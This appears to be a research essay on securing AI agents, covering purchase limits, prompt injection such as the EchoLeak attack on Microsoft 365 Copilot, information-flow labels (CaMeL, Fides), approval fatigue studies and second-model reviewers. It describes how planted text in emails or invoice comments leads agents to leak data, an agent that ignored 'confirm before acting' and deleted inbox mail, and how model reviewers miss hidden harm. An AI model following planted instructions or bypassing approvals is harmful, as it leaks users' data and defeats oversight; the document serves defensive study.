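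Controls can satisfy the condition without being useful, for example by refusing every email. The condition also depends on the software translating the policy accurately. If the policy names the auditor and the software translates this into an address that forwards mail to her whole firm, the check would pass and the summary would reach people the employee never approved.

Tools can also change after a company sets its policy. If the mail tool begins to store copies with an outside company, its name and arguments may stay the same while its effects grow. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. Software could compare a new version's contract with the old one and require a new approval if the effects had grown. But many services run on somebody else's computers, where a company cannot inspect the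 code and has to rely on the developer's description and on what it can observe.

### One purchase, two agents

An agent can also break a limit through several requests that are each allowed. For example, Meng and colleagues describe a rule that permits orders under $50, which an agent can get around by placing two orders of $49. Microsoft acknowledges the same gap in its toolkit, which judged each tool call separately as of April 2026.

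Suppose the warehouse manager asks an agent to buy one label printer, and the agent has two sub-agents try different shops. Since separate limits would allow two printers, the sub-agents need a shared record, and each must reserve the printer before ordering it. The record grants a reservation only if

bought + reserved + requested ≤ limit.

The check and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise both sub-agents could read that one printer remains and both reserve it. The record might develop like this:

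| Time | Event | Bought | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager permits one printer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10:01 | Sub-agent A reserves it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10:02 | Sub-agent B asks for a reservation and gets a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10:03 | A sends its order, but no answer arrives | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10:05 | A repeats the order with the same order number | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10:06 | The shop recognises the number and confirms one order | 1 | 0 | 0 |

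If A tried a different shop after getting no reply at 10:03, the reservation would prevent a second purchase, but the order number would not. A's only reservation belongs to the first order, and the record doesn't allow another while that order's outcome is unknown. This works only if every purchasing tool uses the same record.

This safeguard can stall the work, because if the first shop never answers, the printer stays reserved and nobody can buy one. Releasing the reservation after an hour would let the work continue, but the manager might then receive two printers. Whether to release it depends on the purchase. The manager can return an unwanted printer, but a second transfer of a large sum may be hard to recover.

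The record of earlier requests has to be kept where all the agents' requests pass, which is an argument for a gateway. A check inside sub-agent A's own software has no information about sub-agent B. Meng and colleagues let a rule count earlier requests, which stops the second $49 order, but their extension stores the count in one browser. *Mandato* keeps such counters with the gateway's decision component.

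Limits on purchases are easy to enforce because a program can count items and add up prices. Limits are harder to enforce when an agent reads many records that are harmless individually but together reveal something confidential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found no mechanism in the work it reviewed that limits this kind of accumulation based on the task.

### Withdrawing permission after a request

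Suppose the manager withdraws the grant at 10:04, while sub-agent A is waiting for the shop's answer. This blocks the repeated order at 10:05, but the outcome of the original order is still unknown. The record should therefore keep the reservation and the version of the grant that A used until someone finds out what happened to that order.

What happens next depends on what the shop's system can do. Zhou and Zhang distinguish three abilities that outside services may or may not have: cancelling a submitted request, recognising a repeated one and reporting the outcome. If the shop can only recognise repeated requests, it would not send two printers, but the manager would still not know whether to expect one. A refund may repair the damage if the order has gone through, but a confidential summary can't be made private again after a stranger has read it.

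Where a limit is enforced also affects how quickly access can be revoked. A token that the agent holds may keep working until it expires, whereas a broker that holds the token can refuse the next request immediately. A gateway can also discard requests that are still waiting for a person's approval. It should recheck the grant just before forwarding a request, because an email approved at 10:00 may no longer be permitted when it is sent at 10:20.

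## Can an agent that may read confidential data be kept from passing it on?

Most of the checks described so far depend on the contents of a request, such as the recipient or the amount, so they can miss a leak that combines two permitted actions. Suppose the finance employee's account can also open the payroll file, and her agent copies three lines from it into the email to the auditor, who has no right to see salaries. The agent is allowed to read the file and email the auditor, and the email request does not show where the three lines came from. To stop this leak, software has to keep track of where text came from after the agent has read it.

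### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data it was allowed to read, and called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the assistant could draw on a user's mailbox, stored files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Its permissions worked correctly, since it retrieved only what that user could open.

An outsider could exploit the flaw in Copilot by emailing a user. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering one of the user's questions, text planted in it could make Copilot include confidential details in the answer. When the app displayed the answer, it sent those details to the outsider's server without the user clicking anything. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, so a company that checked only Copilot's list of tools would have missed this leak.

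Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything, and Aim Labs published it in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Those options make Copilot less useful, because an outside message may contain the answer to the user's question.

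Only researchers are known to have exploited the EchoLeak flaw, so Reddy and Gujral slightly overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a live AI system. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Unlike those attacks, EchoLeak did not require the victim to click on anything.

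Microsoft (2025) says it closes the routes by which data can leave, so that it does not have to rely on catching every injection. After a researcher reported a leak through images, Microsoft used fixed rules to block that route and certain untrusted links. This works well against known routes, but EchoLeak got past several safeguards in a row, including a link filter. A company therefore also needs a rule that does not depend on knowing every route.

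### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot had all three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar list into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also includes changing things, such as deleting a file or placing an order.

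The rule is easy to apply because a designer needs only a list of what the agent can read and do. But it also restricts useful agents. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's old mail and sends replies, so a useful version has all three properties. The invoice agent does too, so the rule would block it, as would the ceiling in elastic least privilege. If the company wants to keep the customers' comments, it could have the agent write the summary and let the employee send it. That would take her a few seconds, but the same change would defeat the purpose of a nightly job. Meta would allow an agent with all three properties under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

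An agent that reads strangers' messages and can send email can do damage without any private data. Microsoft gives the example of a tricked assistant that sends colleagues a link to a fake login page. The message comes from the user's real account, so it passes the usual checks for forged senders. Meta's diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), therefore goes too far in labelling every combination of two properties "Safe".

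The rule also restricts an agent based on what might happen, so an invoice agent with all three properties breaks it even on a day when no invoice contains a comment. If the data is labeled, software can instead base restrictions on what the agent actually reads.

### How labels work

Information-flow control gives each piece of data labels that stay with it as the agent uses it. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976, long before language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or whether an outsider could have influenced it.

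When an agent combines two texts, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. It is trusted only if both texts are trusted. If R(x) is the set of people who may read text x, then

R(x and y combined) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. Only people allowed to read both emails may read a reply based on them, and {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software does not let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send it. The same calculation would give an assistant's stored notes a list of permitted readers, which they otherwise lack.

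Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. For an email with recipients Q and text e, it can test two conditions:

1. Only trusted content influenced the agent's decision to send the email.
2. Q ⊆ R(e), so every recipient may read everything that went into the text.

A strict policy requires both. But people often send email to tell somebody something new, so a usable system needs authorized exceptions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish two kinds. Declassification releases restricted data to someone who could not otherwise read it, and endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision.

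Under Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel, the software allows a message if either condition holds and asks the user if neither does. The user can therefore have her agent share a confidential figure with the channel, as long as the agent has read only trusted material. A planted instruction cannot trigger this exception, because reading it makes the agent's context untrusted. But if the agent misread a trusted request and posted the wrong file, the software would let the message through.

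### The invoice task with labels

Suppose the employee and the auditor may read the invoices, and the employee and the payroll manager may read the payroll file. The company's own software fills in invoice numbers and due dates, so these are trusted. The customer wrote the comment on invoice 4417, and it contains an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address. The labels on the agent's context change as follows:

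| What the agent does | Integrity | Who may read everything in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the employee's request | trusted | anyone |
| Searches for overdue invoices | trusted | employee, auditor |
| Reads invoice 4417 with its comment | untrusted | employee, auditor |
| Opens the payroll file, as the comment told it to | untrusted | employee |
| Tries to email the file to the outside address | refused | – |

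The software lets the agent open the payroll file because nothing leaves the company at that point. The email then fails both conditions, because an untrusted comment influenced it and the recipient is not on the list of readers. The software does not have to detect that the comment is an attack.

But the planted comment has also disrupted the real task. The auditor may not read the payroll file, so the agent can no longer send her the summary without approval, even if the summary contains no salaries. The software cannot determine which parts of its context the model used, so it has to treat the summary as if it drew on all of them. Under the strict policy, the agent would have lost permission to email her as soon as it read that or any other customer's comment. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use untrusted text without letting it into the main model's context.

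### CaMeL and Fides

Willison proposed the basic idea in 2023. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, has the planning model write a short program for the task. For the invoices it might look like this:

```
found   = search_invoices(days_overdue > 60)
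details = read_invoices(found)
summary = quarantined_model("list amounts and disputes", details)
send_email(to = auditor, body = summary)
```

An interpreter runs these lines one by one and records which data each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a policy. The quarantined model reads the planted comment in `details`. The comment cannot add a line that opens the payroll file, but it can still distort the summary.

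*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter runs plans written in a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, an error can send the program down a different path. A purpose-built language with simple conditions and a fixed limit on repetition would be easier to analyse.

Fides, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, does not need a complete plan at the start. The agent works in its usual loop, and software labels everything that its tools return. If data has a stricter label than the agent's context, the software stores it separately and shows the model only a name for it, such as `comment_4417`. The model can pass that name to a tool without reading the data. It can also have a quarantined model extract something from the data, or read the data directly, in which case the stricter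 label applies to the agent's context.

Fides can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The invoice agent could use this to check whether the customer disputes the bill. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because a single yes or no leaves little room for a planted instruction. The agent can then email the auditor, whose address came from the employee's trusted request. The policy can allow untrusted text in the body of an email but require a trusted recipient.

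Christodorescu and colleagues point out that both designs assume the agent has tools with clear meanings. The designs therefore do not directly suit an agent that only clicks and types. Zhou and Zhang describe one answer, SPIDES, which labels the parts of a web page and checks clicks and typing against those labels.

### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides in 2025 on AgentDojo, the benchmark that other researchers used to test Progent and the seL4 kernel. It had 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. All three agents below ran on GPT-4o, and the basic agent is an ordinary tool-calling loop. The column for successful attacks counts those that the researchers confirmed by hand, and the other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

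| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the four areas weighted equally, the unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks, the basic agent with label checks 42%, and Fides 50%. Hiding untrusted data therefore recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss "modest", but that is hard to accept for a drop from 84% to 50%.

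The description is more accurate with o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time. Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Its average lead over the basic agent with label checks was 16 percentage points with o1, up from 8 with GPT-4o. Many of GPT-4o's failures were simple mistakes, such as confusing the names of stored data or making an unnecessary call that lowered the integrity of its context.

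Other failures were by design. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right next step depended on what the agent read. Several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy blocked the payment that followed. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes with the stored data, but the software would still refuse those payments unless somebody changed the labels or the policy.

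The zero in the table also depends on how the researchers labelled the data and counted attacks. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels were certain to cover the attacks. A company has to choose its labels without a list of future attacks. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against Fides, which the researchers reclassified after inspection. Across the whole test, the cases they excluded included calls that the policy allowed and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. Those exclusions are reasonable for testing whether the software enforced its policy, but a user might still be unhappy with the altered text.

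### The 2026 successors

Much of the work in 2026 tries to let agents complete tasks that would otherwise be blocked. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a sub-agent keep using tools after it has read untrusted data, which Willison's design forbids. After the sub-agent reads a page on phony.com, for example, its integrity label lists that site as an influence, and the policy determines which tools it may still call. The paper compares its system, ELBA, with CaMeL on 105 combinations of Slack tasks and attacks. With ELBA's policies switched off, most of the tasks it failed were ones the model had refused to do.

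*SPA* (2026) deals with agents that handle several requests in a row. Suppose the invoice agent saves a note about a customer's comment on Monday and uses it for a different task on Tuesday. If the note has lost its label by then, the agent will treat the customer's words as trusted. Meta's rule has a similar gap, since it counts the three properties only within one session. SPA tracks labels across requests, and its extended version of AgentDojo includes tasks that depend on the results of earlier ones.

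*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) considers how finely to label an agent's context. If the whole context has a single label, one customer's comment affects all later work. Separate labels are hard to maintain because a model mixes its sources when it writes. The paper suggests labels that estimate how much information from each source has reached an answer. These estimates could reduce unnecessary refusals, but they provide weaker protection than a fixed rule.

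Labels have also reached products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Fides was available as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, Fides hides all untrusted results from the main model, which requires a second model call when the agent needs to process them. Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub's command-line coding agent. If that agent has read both a stranger's public comment and a private project, it cannot post publicly without review. It can work without interruption on only public or only private projects, whereas the Rule of Two, read strictly, would restrict it from the start.

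### What the guarantee depends on

Labels offer a guarantee only if they are correct. Microsoft's framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse this default. GitHub's tool server labels everything in a private project as trusted, which is reasonable unless an employee pastes in text from an outsider, such as a customer's bug report. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely.

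The checks also have to cover every route by which data can leave. Costa and colleagues' basic version checks tool calls but treats the answer to the user as harmless. EchoLeak leaked data through the answer, so that version would not have stopped it. Their design also allows for checks on answers, and Microsoft now recommends treating a displayed link to an unapproved site as a public channel. In mid-2026, the labels in GitHub's coding agent covered only some of its tools and none from other MCP servers.

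Some information can escape even when the labels and coverage are complete. Suppose an agent reads the payroll file and then opens a public web page only if salaries have risen. It sends no text from the file, but anyone who can see the visit and knows this rule learns that salaries have risen. Fides does not prevent this kind of leak. To do so, it would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

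Like delegation records, labels do not prevent harmful actions that the policy permits. For example, the agent could still send the auditor a summary that a planted comment has falsified. A policy could also require the email's text to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of anything an outsider had written. Zhou and Zhang's warning about short answers also applies, because a false "no" to the question about a dispute could mislead the auditor.

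### Training models to resist

Developers can instead train a model to distinguish its user's instructions from text it has been given to read. This needs no labels or policies and works with any tool. It can also prevent harm that labels miss, since a model that ignores the planted comment writes a correct summary. It also need not block the tasks that Fides did not complete. For example, a well-trained model could do the items on the to-do list in Alice's email and ignore a line that a stranger had added.

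Newer agents seem harder to trick, which is why Meng and colleagues had to test their browser extension with scripts. For a task where mistakes would be easy to correct, a resistant model may be enough.

But an attacker can keep trying, as with a guard that catches 99% of attacks. If a model followed one planted instruction in 1,000 and attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In a public contest that Microsoft ran to test defences against planted instructions, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts. Christodorescu and colleagues add that how often a trained model resists attacks depends on the inputs it receives, so a good score on known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist attacks designed for it.

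Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine both kinds of defence. This is the better approach for an agent that can read sensitive data such as a payroll file. Even if the model is fooled, the labels keep the file from reaching the outside address, provided that they are correct and the software checks every route by which data can leave. Training also makes the labels interfere less with ordinary work. If the model ignores the comment on invoice 4417, it never opens the payroll file, so the auditor is still allowed to read everything in the model's context. Under the Teams-style policy, her summary then goes out without anyone's approval.

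## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

Several of the safeguards described so far leave their hardest cases to a person. Progent asks the user before widening a policy, and Microsoft's label checks ask about messages that fail both conditions. These safeguards therefore depend on how well the user answers.

An approval should show that the user wanted a particular action and make somebody accountable for it. NIST notes that financial transactions and the sharing of health records need a strong form of accountability called non-repudiation, where the person who agreed cannot credibly deny it later. Asking for approval also gives a person a chance to stop something unusual that no rule covers.

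As with other limits, software has to enforce the pause for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher's open-source agent ignored an instruction to "confirm before acting" and began deleting messages from her real inbox. According to *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a skill, a reusable package of instructions for an agent, can also cancel approval steps that exist only in other instructions.

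### The 93% figure

People who get too many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The usual evidence is that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size or time period for it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

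A high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. If only 1% of requests deserved a refusal, an attentive user would approve the other 99%. Anthropic thinks that most approval prompts are for safe, routine commands.

It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design. About half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

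*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Experiments on attention

Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode let through, so having them review the commands as well would have added little.

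Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that drop, but not why testers let through about 83% at the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

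Yan's independent study was less discouraging. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve or reject every action. For the second group, a model cleared some actions first. The third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

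| | Approve everything | Model clears some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group approved about a third of the other unrequested actions.

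Participants with their own rules saw the fewest prompts about unrequested actions but were no more careful with them, approving the largest share of any group. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed the risky actions, but the study cannot show why they approved more. Many also approved things they had earlier said they would never allow. All three groups felt equally in control.

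Yan's participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers. The participants' prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas the testers saw commands. The wording probably helped, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

NIST compares agents' approval prompts with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker with a stolen password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. The reflex to accept is similar, but it is harder to resist with agents because refusing a request usually holds up the user's own work, whereas someone who isn't logging in loses nothing by refusing a login request.

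### Sandboxes, plans and rules

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely inspect or adjust. Other designs are meant to avoid that choice.

A sandbox removes the need for many approval prompts because a command inside it can do little damage. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can isolate shell commands from most files and from the network, and then run them without asking. Anthropic objects to the maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new ability and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also cannot help with actions meant to affect something outside it, such as sending an email.

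Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one that users seem to take more seriously. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce fatigue. But agents change their plans, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, recommends keeping the original boundaries when they do. That requires software to enforce the plan as a task policy.

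Reusable rules work well when they settle a question in advance. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a deny rule in Claude Code blocks an action even in the mode that skips prompts. But participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Broad categories were part of the problem. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride they wanted along with the lounge pass. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, even though every action in that category was unrequested.

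Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, let users set narrower rules when they approve an action. When an agent tries to email a financial report, their ConLeash system lets the user allow particular files to go to a particular recipient, and prompts the user again if either changes. On a benchmark of 984 sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of the permitted calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In a study with 16 people, 41.9% of calls went through without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Only three of the participants said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to make prompts go away, which shows why such a system is needed.

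In 50 real work sessions, 291 calls crossed a boundary the user had set. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while ordinary "always allow" rules caught none. But many of these calls may have been harmless, since Li and colleagues counted any call beyond the earlier permission as a crossing. ConLeash uses a language model to classify each call, which takes 4.7 seconds unless the result is already stored.

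### Predicting the user's answer

Software could instead learn to predict a user's permission decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in various situations. They then predicted each person's further answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when the system was confident. Without any earlier choices from the user, accuracy fell to 66.9%.

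At 85.1% accuracy, about one prediction in seven is wrong. These errors include both sharing data against the user's wishes and withholding data that a task needed. Among the confident predictions, about one in 18 is wrong. A perfect predictor would also copy the user's mistakes, and the study found that participants often gave too much permission or too little. Prediction seems better suited to choosing which option a permission prompt offers first than to releasing bank details.

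### A second model as the approver

Auto mode uses a second model to judge whether an agent's action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the second model's judgment, and text planted in a file does not reach that model directly.

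The review has two stages. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked the blocked actions and cut this to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous ones, so the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

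Independent researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode 128 requests where the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. More than a third of the resulting changes were edits to project files, which auto mode does not review. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, hid the harm inside scripts and other programs that the user had asked the agent to run.

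| Test of auto mode | Danger missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal use | 17% of actions | 0.4% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of actions | not measured |
| Unclear scope (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% of actions | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| Hidden harm (Wu, Chen and colleagues) | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm | 3.9% |

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so Anthropic's own model might do better. But no reviewer, human or model, can judge a script's effects from its name alone. In one of their examples, the command `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

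Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It gives the second model a short report of what changed, then keeps or discards the result. The hidden harm occurred in only 7.8% of the tasks that contained it, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When the model had to predict the effects instead, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked just as many harmless tasks. The improvement came from evidence about the effects rather than from a stricter reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test Caper against scripts that an attacker has written to appear harmless during the trial run.

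Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its newest models without auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence. He doubts it could stop a software package whose setup instructions fetch a second, malicious package, and he would rather keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach.

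Many users now get this reviewer without choosing it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in it on every plan.

### Approvals for the invoice task

If the invoice agent needed approval for every action, the finance employee would see 42 prompts: one for the search, 40 for the invoices and one for the email. The email is the only action that sends data out, and its prompt would come after 41 harmless ones.

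The search and the reads need no approval, because her request covers them and the task policy limits them to overdue invoices. Adding up the amounts and drafting the summary need none either, because they affect nothing outside the agent's workspace. The email needs approval if the agent has read customers' comments, because a comment could have distorted the summary and a sent email can't be recalled. If the invoice service had removed the comments, the policy's check on the recipient would probably be enough.

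A prompt such as "Allow `send_email`?" gives her nothing to judge. A better one might look like this:

```
Send this email?

To:       the auditor (named in your request)
Copies:   none
Content:  full text below
Sources:  40 invoices, 3 with comments by customers
Warning:  the search found 40 invoices, the summary lists 39
          missing: invoice 4417
Undo:     you can cancel until 10:25, but not after that
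```

Ordinary software should fill in these lines, because a tricked agent could describe its own email misleadingly. If a planted comment had made the agent leave a debt out of the summary, the warning would reveal the debt, which the employee might not notice was missing from reading the summary. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked programs that an agent had written and that contained hidden defects. In 23 of 71 cases, they used only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its work.

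The last line uses Yan's idea of a short countdown during which the user can still cancel. Yan suggests it for reversible actions, and sending the email is reversible for the five minutes it is held in a queue. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also wanted to be able to work out afterwards what had happened, so the system should store the prompt with her answer. Her approval should cover only this text and this recipient.

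If the agent tries to copy in a stranger, the software should refuse without asking the user, who might click "allow" by reflex and let the attack succeed.

### Should a person approve every high-impact action?

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* cites a recommendation by Shavit and colleagues that people approve consequential or irreversible actions. Anthropic's results partly support this, because most of its reviewer's mistakes were about whether the user had consented, which the user knows better than any model. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

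The objection is that people cannot keep up. Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each of which makes a tool call every ten seconds, and 1% of the calls are high-impact. One reviewer would get 72 requests an hour, more than one a minute. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that fatigue compounds when one person reviews many agents, although its evidence comes from a simulation. Systems can instead act unless somebody objects, or act first and inform the person afterwards. Both save time, but neither is safe for a large payment if the reviewer is away.

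The experiments show that routine approvals are a weak safeguard, so the opponents are right about those. But the experiments did not test a rare, well-explained request about something the reviewer really stood to lose, so they do not refute Shavit and colleagues. Still, testers who had seen few prompts caught only 17% of dangerous commands, so it is risky to assume that a rare prompt will get a careful answer. A company can test its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that would run nothing even if approved and counting how many refuse it.

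## What do security agencies recommend, and what do organisations do?

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that rules out the invoice agent, because it reads confidential invoices.

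The agencies divide the risks into five kinds and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | an agent has more access than its job requires | an attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | software checks permissions only once, or agents are poorly separated | a support agent keeps relying on old authorization decisions after an attacker takes over one of its components |
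| Behaviour | an agent does something its owner did not intend | an agent that installs updates also deletes the firewall's logs, because an insider asked it to |
| Structural | failures spread between connected agents and tools | overloaded agents accept each other's false results, and one picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | nobody can work out who or what caused an action | several agents together make a wrong payment, and the logs do not show which one went wrong |

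These kinds overlap. The agencies list the deleted firewall logs under behaviour, but the agent did what the insider asked. He was not allowed to delete the logs himself, so the agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A more careful model might have refused, but a check on the insider's own permissions would have stopped the deletion whatever the model did.

### The procurement agent

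In the privilege scenario, an organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually come to trust whatever the procurement agent tells them. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every request came from a trusted agent.

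The agencies don't explain how an attacker who controls a minor tool gains control of the payments. The most likely route is prompt injection, since they note elsewhere that a tool can send instructions back to the model along with its results. In that case, the attacker wouldn't need a password or a flaw in the payment system.

One of their remedies is to divide the work among agents with separate roles, such as a reader and an "actuator" that carries out actions. If the minor tool belonged to a reader with no access to payments, the attacker could not pay himself directly. He could still have the reader report a false invoice to the actuator, so the payment system would also need its own rule, such as paying only the suppliers and amounts listed in a signed contract.

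### Controls over an agent's life

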